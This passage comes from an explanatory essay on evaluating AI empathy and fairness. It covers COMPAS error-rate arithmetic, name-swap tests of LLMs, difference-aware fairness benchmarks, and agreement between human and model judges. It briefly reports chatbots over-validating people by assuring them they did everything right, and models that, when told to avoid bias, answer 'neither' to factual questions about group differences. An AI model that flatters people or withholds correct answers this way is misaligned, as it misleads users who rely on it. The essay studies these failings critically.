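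Much of procedure can be measured, even though it lies outside the output. An auditor can check whether applicants received reasons, whether anyone read their appeals, and how often an appeal changed the result. These checks suit the socio-technical approach, which already counts the organisation as part of the system. But reasons raise the same difficulty as condolences. The applicant is owed the actual grounds for the decision, and a language model can write a plausible explanation for almost any refusal, so the wording alone can't confirm that the stated grounds are the actual ones.

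### Measuring expressed empathy and saying so

The main reply to the sceptics is that evaluators can limit the score to expressed empathy, meaning the wording of a response, and say so in the report. Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues ask in *In praise of empathic AI* how a machine's expressions of empathy make people feel, and leave aside whether there is any feeling behind them. They think such expressions could improve human welfare, partly because AI can simulate empathy without some of the biases that affect people's own. Someone with nobody to talk to at night may be glad of a kind reply without caring whether the machine feels anything.

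Restricting measurement to the output matters little in some uses and a great deal in others. Schaich Borg and Read (2024) argue in *What Is Required for Empathic AI?* that different applications need different sets of the capabilities grouped under empathy, and illustrate this with three medical cases. A tool that helps a hospital rewrite its appointment letters arguably needs only considerate wording. A companion for a lonely person arguably needs more if that person has no one who cares about them.

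An evaluator who scores only expressed empathy also concedes a good deal to the sceptics. The evaluator can say that a chatbot writes more empathic messages than a doctor, but not that it is more empathic. A high score also cannot show that a chatbot is an adequate replacement for a counsellor, since both would get the same score for the same transcript.

The evaluator should also tell raters when an AI wrote the text, because people who use a chatbot normally know what it is. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* describes an earlier experiment in which people received replies to their own situations. The AI's replies generally made them feel more heard than human replies did, but when the replies were accurately labeled, people felt equally heard by both. An evaluator who hid the source would have reported an advantage for the AI that was absent when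 people knew the source.

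## Can fairness be given one definition?

Evaluators of fairness often have records of what happened after a decision, which nobody has for empathy. Courts know which released defendants were rearrested, and banks know which borrowers repaid. Researchers have used such records to define fairness with several different formulas, but when base rates differ between groups, a system that satisfies one formula usually has to violate another.

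### Six measures

Suppose a court uses software that scores defendants on their risk of reoffending and flags those above a cutoff. Four common measures of fairness each require a different probability to be the same for every group of defendants. Demographic parity, for example, requires that defendants in groups A and B be equally likely to be flagged, or P(flagged | A) = P(flagged | B).

| Measure | Probability that must be equal | Moral idea |
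|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | P(flagged) | Groups should share a burden or benefit in proportion to their size |
| Equalized odds | P(flagged, given no reoffence) and P(not flagged, given a reoffence) | People who behave alike should run the same risk of a mistake |
| Predictive parity | P(reoffends, given flagged) | A flag should be equally strong evidence against anyone |
| Calibration | P(reoffends, given score s), for every score s | A score should mean the same thing whoever receives it |

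In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) considers demographic parity suitable for jobs and university admissions, where law or policy may call for proportionate numbers, but hard to justify for predictions of reoffending. Predictive parity and calibration are similar, but a score can be calibrated without satisfying predictive parity. If most flagged people in group A have a 90% risk and most in group B have a 60% risk, every score may be accurate even though a flag indicates a higher risk in group A.

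Individual fairness is the idea that like cases deserve like treatment. It requires |S(x) − S(y)| ≤ d(x, y), where S is a person's score and d measures how much two people differ in relevant respects. Most of the difficulty lies in choosing d, because someone has to decide, for instance, whether two defendants with the same arrest record are alike if the police patrol one's neighbourhood far more heavily.

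Counterfactual fairness, which Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017, compares each person with themselves. The decision should be as likely as it would have been if the same person had belonged to another group. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) gives the condition as

P(Ŷₐ = o | Z = z, A = a) = P(Ŷₐ′ = o | Z = z, A = a)

Here A is the person's actual group, Z is the other information about them, o is an outcome, and Ŷₐ′ is the prediction they would have received as a member of group a′. The moral idea is that group membership should not cause the decision. To calculate the right-hand side, an evaluator needs a theory of what else would have been different about the person. A defendant of another race might also have grown up elsewhere and had a different arrest record.

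HumaniBench's fairness score, an average of accuracy across social attributes, matches none of the six.

### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known dispute over these measures began in 2016 and concerned COMPAS, a tool from the company Northpointe that rates defendants' risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. Broward County, Florida, used it mainly to decide whether to release people before trial. Reporters at ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, obtained the county's scores for 2013 and 2014 and matched them with later criminal records. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending and a score of 5 or more as a flag. The percentages here come from ProPublica's published counts.

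| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Reoffended (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Flagged | 59% | 35% |
| Flagged, among those who did not reoffend (false positive rate) | 45% | 23% |
| Not flagged, among those who reoffended (false negative rate) | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, among those flagged (PPV) | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica emphasised the error rates. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS was nearly twice as likely to flag Black defendants as White ones. Among those who did reoffend, it was much more likely to miss White defendants than Black ones. COMPAS therefore failed equalized odds, and both kinds of error worked against Black defendants.

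Northpointe replied that this was the wrong test. The company pointed to the last row of the table, the positive predictive value (PPV), which shows that a flag was about equally likely to be correct for both groups. Flores and colleagues, who also criticised ProPublica's analysis, found that the scores were also calibrated. An earlier Northpointe study had found that COMPAS ranked pairs of defendants by risk about equally well for White (69%) and Black (67%) defendants.

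Raising ProPublica's cutoff, which some critics thought was too low, does not remove the disparity. When ProPublica counted only defendants with scores of 8 to 10 as flagged, Black defendants were three times as likely as White defendants to be wrongly flagged.

### Why the error rates had to differ

Chouldechova showed that the two sides' figures are connected by simple arithmetic. Take a group of N people with base rate p. The group contains Np reoffenders, and the software flags all of them except the share it misses, the false negative rate (FNR). This gives the number of true positives:

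TP = Np × (1 − FNR)

PPV is the share of flagged people who are true positives, TP/(TP + FP). Rearranging this gives the number of false positives:

FP = TP × (1 − PPV)/PPV

The false positive rate (FPR) is FP divided by the N(1 − p) people who do not reoffend. After substitution, N cancels:

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR, the last two factors are identical. The false positive rates then depend only on p/(1 − p), the odds of reoffending, and differ whenever the base rates do. For example, suppose both of these groups have a PPV of 70% and an FNR of 30%.

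| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reoffenders | 500 (50%) | 200 (20%) |
| Reoffenders flagged | 350 | 140 |
| Everyone flagged | 500 | 200 |
| Non-reoffenders flagged | 150 of 500 | 60 of 800 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 7.5% |

The odds of reoffending are four times as high in group A, so a person in group A who will not reoffend is four times as likely to be flagged.

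The court could equalise the false positive rates, but only by making the predictions worse in another way. If it raised group B's rate to 30%, the software would flag 240 non-reoffenders in that group, and only 37% of the people flagged there would be reoffenders. If it lowered group A's rate to 7.5% and kept PPV at 70%, the software would miss 82.5% of group A's reoffenders.

Much of the COMPAS gap has the same cause. If the tool's positive predictive value and false negative rate for White defendants had matched those for Black defendants, the false positive rate for White defendants would have been 27%, still far below the 45% for Black defendants.

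Chouldechova's identity is about a yes-or-no flag. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem about the scores themselves. It concerns three conditions:

- Scores are calibrated within each group.
- Reoffenders have the same average score in both groups.
- Non-reoffenders have the same average score in both groups.

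Each condition has a moral justification. Without calibration, a judge has a reason to treat two people with the same score differently if they belong to different groups. Without equal averages, non-reoffenders in one group get higher scores even though they "have done nothing to warrant these higher scores".

By the theorem, all three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect. Suppose a group has base rate p, and the average score is y for its reoffenders and x for its non-reoffenders. Calibration makes the group's average score equal to its base rate, so py + (1 − p)x = p, which rearranges to x = [p/(1 − p)](1 − y). The other two conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups. With base rates of 50% and 20%, x must therefore equal both 1 − y and a quarter of 1 − y. This is possible only if y = 1 and x = 0, which means every reoffender scores 100%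 and everyone else scores zero.

When base rates are equal, software can meet all three conditions by giving everyone the same score, but a judge could not use that score to distinguish between individuals. The theorem holds even if the software has no data on anyone's group, and it also applies to estimates made by people.

### Can evaluators avoid the conflict?

An evaluator might settle for approximate fairness, but Kleinberg and colleagues proved that meeting their conditions approximately requires approximately equal base rates or approximately perfect prediction. With the PPV and FNR from the example, base rates of 22% and 20% give false positive rates of 8.5% and 7.5%, a gap that few people would object to. Better prediction also helps. If PPV rose to 95% and FNR fell to 5%, the false positive rates for groups A and B would be 5% and 1.25%. The ratio would still be four to one, but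 many fewer people would be wrongly flagged. COMPAS had neither advantage, since the base rates were 12 points apart and its flags were right for only about 65% of defendants.

Another approach is to choose the measure by the harm at stake, as in the earlier example of the bank that should look at loans people can't repay. When a flag can keep someone in jail, the false positive rate matters a great deal. Chouldechova shows how to turn a gap in error rates into a gap in penalties. If a COMPAS flag added six months to a sentence, Black defendants who did not reoffend would serve on average 1.3 months more than White defendants who did not reoffend (6 × 0.214).

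*HALF* (2025) applies similar reasoning to language models by giving fairness tests a weight of 3, 2 or 1 according to how severe the harm could be. General-purpose chatbots get the lowest weight because their users can usually look elsewhere. This weight might suit a question about films but seems less suitable for one about whether to see a doctor.

People also disagree about the size of harms. Chouldechova cites estimates that failing to flag a reoffender is from 2.6 to more than 15 times as harmful as flagging someone wrongly. In *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, Kasy (2024) objects that most definitions of fairness reflect the decision-maker's interests, such as profit, and proposes studying how automated decisions change people's welfare. Predictive parity fits this description fairly well, since a lender can use it to check whether approved borrowers repay at the same rate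 in each group, but not to learn what happens to rejected applicants. *Defining and Designing Fair Algorithms*, a 2018 tutorial at the International Conference on Machine Learning, warned that nearly all the prominent definitions can cause serious harm when developers use them as objectives.

Critics can also question the recorded outcomes. ProPublica and Northpointe both counted a new arrest as reoffending, but the police don't catch everyone who reoffends. Suppose 40% of each of two groups reoffend, and the police arrest 90% of the reoffenders in one group and 60% in the other. The recorded base rates would be 36% and 24%, even though the true rates were equal. Software calibrated to those records would overstate the first group's risk relative to the second's, much as the hospital algorithm understated Black patients' needs by predicting cost. This objection could remove the conflict in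 some cases, but it would require independent evidence of how many people actually reoffended.

Errors in the records can also affect some fairness measures more than others. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica had kept some reoffenders whom its two-year rule should have excluded. Correcting this lowered the overall reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. The false positive and false negative rates barely changed, because each is calculated only among people with the same outcome. PPV did change, because it is calculated across both reoffenders and non-reoffenders. If the error rates stayed exactly the same, the overall PPV would fall from 61% to about 52%. ProPublica's main finding therefore still holds, but COMPAS flags look less reliable than they did to either side.

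The remaining dispute is about values. Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one", and Kleinberg and colleagues decline to recommend any of their conditions over the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* distinguishes the complaint that someone was treated worse than other people from the complaint that they were treated worse than they should have been. A defendant who stays in jail because he was wrongly flagged can make the second complaint however other groups are treated. A court could equalise the false positive rates by wrongly flagging more White defendants, but this would not help him.

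No formula can determine which complaint should count for more, so a single definition for every use seems unattainable. But a court can choose one measure for one decision and use the identity to calculate the resulting errors, such as the 82.5% of reoffenders that the software would miss in the example.

### Swapping names in a prompt

These group measures are hard to apply to a chatbot. When someone asks for a cover letter or advice about back pain, the model makes no yes-or-no prediction, and usually no later outcome shows whether the response was right, so there is no false positive rate to compare. Counterfactual fairness is easier to adapt, because an evaluator can change only the name or group in a prompt. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026), for example, attaches eight identities to the same requests for advice, each either younger or older, male or female, and US-born or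 immigrant.

Two good replies may use different words, so *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* requires similar behaviour on the task rather than identical text. Swap tests are simpler than the original idea of counterfactual fairness because they change the words that identify a person, but not the other things that might have been different in that person's life.

OpenAI used the method on ChatGPT by varying the user's name. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, which covers six models and millions of interactions, a model judge looked for harmful stereotypes and human raters checked its judgments. The highest rate of harmful gender stereotypes was about 2%, in stories by GPT-3.5 Turbo, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT has much less gender bias than all of us*. Newer models generally had lower rates, and those for ethnicity were between 0.1% and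 1%. OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* cautions that the study mostly covers English, two genders and four racial or ethnic groups, and that many users never give a name.

Swap tests can find much larger effects when the model has to make a definite choice. *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) gave five language models 9,346 emergency cases based on real hospital records, each in a female and a male version. The models assigned each version an urgency level from 1 (most urgent) to 5. Changing the patient's gender and first name changed the level in 9.9% of cases for GPT-4.1-Nano and in 43.8% for Nemotron-3-Super.

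DeepSeek-V3.1 gave the woman and the man different urgency ratings in 12% of pairs. In those pairs, it rated the woman less urgent 2.15 times as often as the man. For chest pain, it rated the woman less urgent in 91 pairs and the man in 10. Yet DeepSeek was also well calibrated. Among patients it put at the same level, the hospital had admitted women and men at rates within 1.3 percentage points of each other. Both results can be true because DeepSeek rated the woman less urgent in about 8% of all pairs and the man in about 4%, a difference too small to change the admission rates much, so a hospital that checked only calibration would have missed the gap in ratings.

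However, a model may change its answer after a gender swap because the wording changed, rather than because the gender did. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. When they paraphrased a sentence instead, it changed 14.1%. They argue that a swap test needs to be compared with a paraphrase that changes about as many words as the swap does.

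They then rechecked a published study of medical advice using two Llama models from Meta. Only 5 of 120 tests showed a larger effect than paraphrasing did, and all five concerned an expressive writing style rather than gender. In a test of decisions about matters such as loans and jobs, none of the 14 comparisons by race, gender or age showed a larger effect than paraphrasing did.

These results don't show that the models are unbiased. The medical recheck used only 100 cases, and a paraphrase that accidentally changes the meaning makes real bias harder to detect. Yang and colleagues did find bias with the same method when they asked models whether short biographies described a professor or a nurse. Changing a biography from male to female consistently made "professor" less likely, though rarely by enough to change the answer.

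The direction of the changes is therefore better evidence of gender bias than their number. Young and Matthews also ran their cases without the patient's name, age or gender, which leaves little to distinguish the two versions. DeepSeek still gave different answers in 11.9% of pairs, so most of its changes probably came from instability. But its tilt against women disappeared, with the ratio falling from 2.15 to 1.00. Nemotron gave different answers in 63.5% of pairs, more than before, so its high rate is weak evidence of gender bias. Gemini-3-Flash's rate, by contrast, fell from 11.7% to 0.5%.

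Telling the models to be fair brought Gemini's ratio closer to one without reducing the number of changes, but it raised GPT-4.1-Nano's share of changed answers from 9.9% to 38.1%.

### When equal treatment is the wrong answer

Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fairness through Difference Awareness* that the assumption behind swap tests, that the answer should stay the same, is sometimes wrong. Suppose a US clothing shop that bans headwear at work asks a model which item it may refuse to let a job applicant wear, a baseball cap or a hijab. The correct answer is the cap, because employers must reasonably accommodate religious practice, so a model that treats the two alike gets the law wrong. Of the 37 earlier fairness benchmarks that Wang and colleagues reviewed, 32 rewarded equal treatment.

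They wrote eight benchmarks with 2,000 questions each. Four are about facts, such as the law or which groups are overrepresented in a job. The other four depend on values, such as which of two insults does more harm. In each benchmark, half the questions call for distinguishing between groups and half call for treating them the same. They score models on two measures:

- Difference awareness is the share of the first half on which the model picks the right group.
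- Contextual awareness is the number of those correct answers, divided by that number plus the times the model wrongly singles out a group in the second half.

A model that correctly answers 600 questions in the first half and wrongly singles out a group on 300 in the second scores 0.60 for difference awareness (600/1,000) and 0.67 for contextual awareness (600/900). A model that always singles out a group could score 1 for difference awareness, but it would score at most 0.5 for contextual awareness.

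In late 2024, GPT-4o and Google's Gemma-2 9b scored at least 0.95 on two popular fairness tests, but rarely above 0.75 on the new measures. Across ten models, the more capable ones had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness. Instructions to avoid bias usually made difference awareness worse. With these instructions, some models that had correctly named the group overrepresented in an occupation changed their answer to "neither".

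Newer models have similar trouble. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, tested ten models on the four value-based benchmarks. They suspect that models can recognise relevant differences but default to equal treatment because it is the easier rule, so they ask the model whether group membership matters in the situation before asking for its answer. The table gives the share of correct answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna with and without this extra step. The last two columns are calculated from the overall accuracy they report.

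| Subject | Groups differ, one step | Groups differ, two steps | Equal treatment, one step | Equal treatment, two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotyped assumptions | 17% | 42% | 97% | 96% |
| Offensive phrases | 27% | 44% | 92% | 94% |
| Affirmative action | 77% | 90% | 44% | 14% |
| Cultural appropriation | 40% | 56% | 96% | 65% |

The extra step clearly helped with stereotypes and offensive phrases. But on affirmative action questions, the model already favoured one group too often, and the extra step made this worse. It judged that group membership mattered in 96.7% of those questions, when it actually mattered in 50%. Other models started from very different positions. GLM-5.1 picked the right group on only 12% of the affirmative action questions that called for a distinction.

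The explanation for the improvement is also less certain than the improvement itself. When the researchers replaced GPT-5.6-Luna's first judgment with the wrong one, the model still picked the right group for 42.7% of the offensive phrases, compared with 43.9% with the correct judgment. Most of the gain must have come from something other than a better first judgment.

*DART* (2026) reports that training models to notice differences made their answers more accurate but introduced harmful reasoning into some explanations, which needed a further round of training to repair.

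The answer keys for the value-based questions are also open to dispute. One question asks whether there should be a greater effort to increase the representation of Black or White Americans among management analysts, and the answer marked correct is Black Americans. Someone who opposes affirmative action would mark "no additional effort" as correct, and would rank the models differently. Wang and colleagues accept that people will disagree about these questions, and advise users to pick the benchmarks that fit their own purpose and values and generally not to average the eight scores.

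## Who should judge whether a reply is empathic?

Empathy scores depend on who judges the replies, just as the top rank in a fairness test depends partly on who writes the answer key. There is no later outcome to check empathy scores against. An evaluator can ask the person who received the reply, other readers, people trained in counselling or communication, or another language model. These judges often disagree about the same reply, so researchers usually begin by measuring how much they disagree.

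### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two raters read the same 100 replies and mark each one as empathic or not.

| | B: empathic | B: not empathic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: empathic | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| A: not empathic | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

They agree on 80 replies. But both call most replies empathic, so they would often agree even if they handed out their marks at random. Both would say "empathic" 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and "not empathic" 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2), which makes 68% agreement by chance. Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that the raters actually fill:

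κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If each rater had called only half the replies empathic and they had still agreed on 80% of them, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa 0.60.

On a rating scale, small disagreements should count less than large ones. Quadratically weighted kappa weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so on a five-point scale a 5 against a 4 counts as 1, and a 5 against a 1 counts as 16. By convention, kappa values from 0.4 to 0.6 indicate moderate agreement and higher values substantial agreement, but these cutoffs are arbitrary. It is more useful to compare kappa with how well experts agree on the same task.

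### Experts, crowdworkers and models

Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, using 200 text conversations in which one person described a problem and another person tried to support them. They took 50 conversations from each of four datasets, each with its own rating scheme.

| Scheme | Conversations | Components | Scale |
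|---|---|---|---|
| Empathetic Dialogues | Crowdworkers talking about an assigned emotion | 3 | 1 to 5 |
| EPITOME | Mental-health posts on Reddit, each with one reply | 3 | 0 to 2 |
| Perceived Empathy | Spoken accounts of a personal situation, each with one written reply | 9 | 1 to 7 |
| Lend an Ear | Four-minute chats in which people supported an AI partner with a work problem | 6 | 1 to 5 |

Three experts, two of them senior professors of communication, each gave 1,050 ratings across the 21 components. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each gave the same number. The models gave similar ratings, and the main results use Gemini's. Another 2,844 ratings came from crowdworkers, most of whom the datasets' original creators had hired.

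Median agreement across the components, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.58 between pairs of experts, 0.60 between the experts and Gemini, and 0.33 between the experts and the crowdworkers. A later passage in the paper gives 0.20 for the crowdworkers, but the published figures for each component support 0.33. Northwestern University's *What chatbots can teach humans about empathy*, which reports the study's publication in Nature Machine Intelligence, describes the models as almost as good as the experts and much better than ordinary people.

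The comparison slightly favors Gemini. The researchers compared its ratings with the median of the three experts' ratings, which evens out each expert's quirks, but they compared the experts with one another individually. Gemini's prompt also contained three examples that experts had scored. The 0.60 therefore doesn't show that Gemini is a better judge than an expert, although Gemini comes close to the experts on most components.

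The crowdworkers who rated the EPITOME replies had up to an hour of training, and their kappas with the experts were 0.70, 0.51 and 0.37, compared with a median of 0.33 for all schemes. Kumar and colleagues are right that training doesn't close the gap between crowdworkers and experts, but it may well narrow it. EPITOME's shorter scale and different texts could also explain the better results.

The experts were three of the paper's authors. They rated with little preparation because the researchers wanted everyone to answer the same simple questions. Experts who train together on a shared coding guide usually agree more, so 0.58 is probably a low estimate of how well experts can agree.

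### Asking a question and showing understanding

Agreement varied widely between components. The expert figures below are the median of the three pairs.

| Component | Scheme | Experts with each other | Experts with Gemini | Experts with crowd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practical advice | Perceived Empathy | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Exploring the person's feelings | EPITOME | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Encouraging elaboration | Lend an Ear | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
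| Unsolicited advice | Lend an Ear | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| Expressing warmth or concern | EPITOME | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Dismissing emotions | Lend an Ear | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Paraphrasing to show understanding | Lend an Ear | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| Validating emotions | Lend an Ear | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Interpreting the person's feelings | EPITOME | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.37 |

Experts agree most often about what is visible in the text, such as whether a reply asks a question or gives advice. They agree less about whether it conveys understanding, because that depends partly on what the writer meant and how the recipient would take it.

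Researchers have widely used EPITOME to score empathy in text, but experts rate only one of its three components consistently, which is a problem for scores that add the three together. Kumar and colleagues attribute the inconsistency to loose definitions, and the figures for individual experts fit that explanation. On interpreting feelings, two experts agreed well (0.62), but the third differed from both (0.26 and 0.29), as might happen if one person had read the question differently.

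Interpretation can be rated with some consistency. In *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using Large Language Model–Based Assessments*, which covers 1,573 therapy sessions, it was the most reliably rated of four empathy dimensions, with an intraclass correlation (another measure of agreement) of 0.749. Emotional reactions were the least reliably rated, at 0.601. That check used only 50 utterances, and its figures aren't directly comparable with kappas, but it suggests that the difficulty of rating interpretation depends on how a scheme defines it and what kind of text people apply the scheme to.

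Under the Perceived Empathy scheme, experts rated separately whether a reply would make someone feel understood, validated, affirmed, accepted, cared for and seen. Their ratings were so closely correlated that the separate scores add little. The scheme also supplies nine of the 21 components, so its fairly high agreement strongly influences the overall median.

Gemini did worst on dismissive replies, where its kappa with the experts was only 0.17. The median of 0.60 does not show this weakness, which would matter to a hospital that wanted a model judge mainly to catch harmful replies.

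Scoring the judges by accuracy would have hidden much of this. Many researchers treat the experts' median rating as the right answer and calculate an F1 score, which combines precision and recall. By that measure, the experts themselves averaged 63.9 on EPITOME and 32.0 on Perceived Empathy. The second score is lower largely because Perceived Empathy uses a seven-point scale and EPITOME a three-point one, which makes exact matches harder, and a rating of 5 counts as completely wrong when the median is 6.

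### Choosing the better of two replies

Judges can also compare replies instead of rating them. *HEART* (2026), from the company Hippocratic AI and three US universities, uses 300 conversations in which someone is seeking emotional support. Twelve people and 16 models wrote the supporter's next message, with three of the people responding to each conversation. Human annotators then chose the more supportive of two messages without written criteria. Model judges from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families compared the same pairs using criteria such as whether a reply addresses the details of the person's situation.

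Across 1,125 comparisons, the model judges agreed with people 78.7% of the time, and people agreed with one another 79.5% of the time. With two options, chance agreement is about 50%, so these figures correspond to kappas of roughly 0.57 and 0.59. They are very close to the results of Kumar and colleagues, even though the texts, judges and task differed.

Where the human annotators had no clear consensus, agreement fell to 61.3%. Some of this drop was unavoidable, since no judge can fully agree with people who disagree with each other. But when the model judges disagreed with the annotators, the models tended to prefer warm messages that could have gone to anyone, such as "I'm really sorry you're feeling this way."

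Hippocratic AI's own model, Polaris 4.0, ranked second to GPT-5, and the paper emphasizes Polaris's response speed. The company therefore has an interest in the ranking, though less obviously in the agreement figures.

In *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026) tested whether readers prefer the conversations that a model judge scores highly. In their experiment, 968 people practised supporting an AI partner, and some received coaching from a model. The model judge scored each conversation by adding its ratings for three desirable behaviours, such as validating emotions, and subtracting its ratings for three undesirable ones, such as giving unsolicited advice. Scores could range from −12 to 12. The researchers then showed 150 new readers pairs of conversations about the same problem.

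| Difference in the judge's scores | Readers who chose the higher-scored conversation |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 51% |
| 5 points | 73% |
| 10 points | 93% |

The judge's score is good for telling poor conversations from excellent ones but useless for ranking two that are a point apart. Across all 150 conversations, the readers' ranking and the ranking by the judge's scores had a correlation of 0.75.

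Coaching raised people's scores by about 2.9 points. On the paper's fitted curve, a difference of that size means readers would prefer the coached conversation 58% of the time, although the paper reports about two-thirds. Either figure is a real improvement, but the lower one shows that a gain that looks large on a judge's scale can be hard for readers to notice.

### What agreement with people leaves open

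Critics of model judges accept most of these figures but dispute what they prove. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) point out in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* that researchers have justified model judges mainly by showing that their scores correlate with human scores. Such correlation shows only convergent validity, and the human ratings are often unsound. Reviews of the field have found missing definitions and vague instructions in human evaluations, so a judge may agree closely with people who were rating the wrong thing.

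A judge may also apply its own idea of a criterion instead of the one in its instructions. Chehbouni and colleagues cite evidence that models mix up separate qualities, such as fluency and relevance. A judge of empathy could likewise give a well-written reply extra marks for understanding. That would be consistent with Desai and colleagues' finding that benchmarks with model judges produce similar rankings.

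Better instructions bring model judges' ratings closer to human ratings. *Artificial Authority*, a review of model judges in healthcare, describes a study by Li and colleagues of 859 text-based therapy sessions. Four models rated the working relationship between counsellor and client. Detailed guidelines raised their average correlation with human ratings by about 24%, and GPT-4's correlation on whether the two people liked each other rose by 76%. Even so, the best setup reached an overall correlation of only about 0.50 with human experts, so the models' ratings accounted for about a quarter of the variation in the experts' ratings.

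Model judges may also favour writing like their own. This is a concern in *HEART*, whose judges came from the same families as many of the models they ranked. But its human annotators also preferred the model's message to the human one in 46.8% of comparisons and the human one in 35.8%, with the rest tied. Leaving out ties, the models won 57% of the time. With model judges, the models' messages won 53.3% of the time, although that figure may count only messages that won on every criterion. These results don't show that model judges favour machine writing in general more than people do, but they don't rule out favouritism within a family. An evaluator could test for that by checking whether Claude, for example, ranks Claude's replies higher than the other judges do.

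The evidence for shared blind spots is stronger. *HEART*'s judges agreed with one another 85.9% of the time, more often than they agreed with people (78.7%). If their departures from human choices had been independent, any two judges would have agreed only about 66% of the time (0.787² + 0.213²). Part of the excess is harmless, since individual people choose inconsistently, and more consistent judges will sometimes agree with each other and disagree with a person. But a panel of three models clearly doesn't provide three independent opinions, and adding more models won't correct a bias toward generic warmth that they all share.

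Matthew Groh, who co-wrote both papers by Kumar and colleagues, told Northwestern University that chatbots can over-validate, for instance by assuring someone that they did everything right when they didn't. He thinks models still have to learn from experts when to confront people. A judge with the same weakness could give such a reply high marks for validating emotions.

### The person who received the reply

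Experts are not obviously the right standard either. In the Perceived Empathy dataset, the people who had described their problems also rated the replies they received. On six components with these ratings, the median kappa was 0.33 between recipients and crowdworkers, but only 0.11 between recipients and experts, which is barely better than chance.

This result is a problem for anyone who validates a model judge against experts. If the question is whether a reply made someone feel understood, the recipient is best placed to know, and a judge that matched the experts perfectly would still be a poor guide.

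Kumar and colleagues offer another explanation, that recipients and crowdworkers may both rate generously out of politeness. The crowdworkers did give higher ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 components. They also missed things the experts caught. In 48% of the Lend an Ear replies that experts found dismissive, at least one crowdworker saw validation or understanding. When one supporter wrote that everyone wishes things were different, the experts marked this as dismissive because it treated the person's own trouble as something that happens to everybody. Four crowdworkers interpreted it in four different ways, and only one of them found it dismissive.

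Recipients may overlook such a remark because they can tell that the other person means well. The experts can still be right, since a reply that feels kind at the time may discourage someone from saying more. Experts can judge whether a reply follows practices that tend to help people, and recipients can say how it felt.

The person who wrote the reply seems to be the least useful judge. In the coaching experiment, participants said they had shown understanding "quite a bit" or "very much" in 87% of their conversations, and the model judge agreed in 9%. Writers' self-ratings were almost unrelated to the judge's scores. The judge may have been too harsh, since experts agree only moderately about this component, but harshness alone would not have removed the relationship between the two sets of ratings.

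### Is disagreement an error?

Kappa counts disagreement between raters as error. That is reasonable when one rater has misread the instructions, but less so when two careful people from different backgrounds interpret the same sentence differently. In *User evaluation of AI- and human-generated responses in digital health communication*, most participants rated a language model's replies as more empathic than human ones. More educated participants were more likely to do so and older ones slightly less likely, though these and other characteristics explained only a small part of the variation. An evaluator who hired mostly young graduates would probably have reported a somewhat larger advantage for the model.

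Most datasets can't reveal such differences, because they have three to five raters per item and record little about them. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, recruited 123 people in the United States, spread across age, racial and ethnic groups, and had all of them rate the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations. The dataset keeps each person's ratings along with their age group, gender, and race or ethnicity. The same design would work for empathy, which the dataset doesn't cover.

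A safety expert also labelled every conversation, and a panel of other experts checked the labels. The expert label differed from the raters' majority view in 34% of conversations. As with empathy, the experts were stricter than the raters, with the expert saying "unsafe" and the majority "safe" in 30% of conversations, and the reverse in 4%.

A majority label doesn't show how close the vote was. A conversation would count as safe even if 51 of the 104 raters whose work passed the quality checks had found it unsafe. A developer would want to know if most of those 51 belonged to the same group.

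Aroyo and colleagues prefer to call such differences diversity rather than bias, but they acknowledge that some disagreement is noise from careless rating or poorly designed questions. They excluded 19 raters for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. But noise is difficult to tell apart from real disagreement, because someone who labels everything "safe" may not be paying attention or may sincerely believe that words on a screen can't hurt anyone. Asking people to rate some items again a month later would help, since sincere ratings are more likely than careless ones to stay the same.

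### Scoring the whole spread of answers

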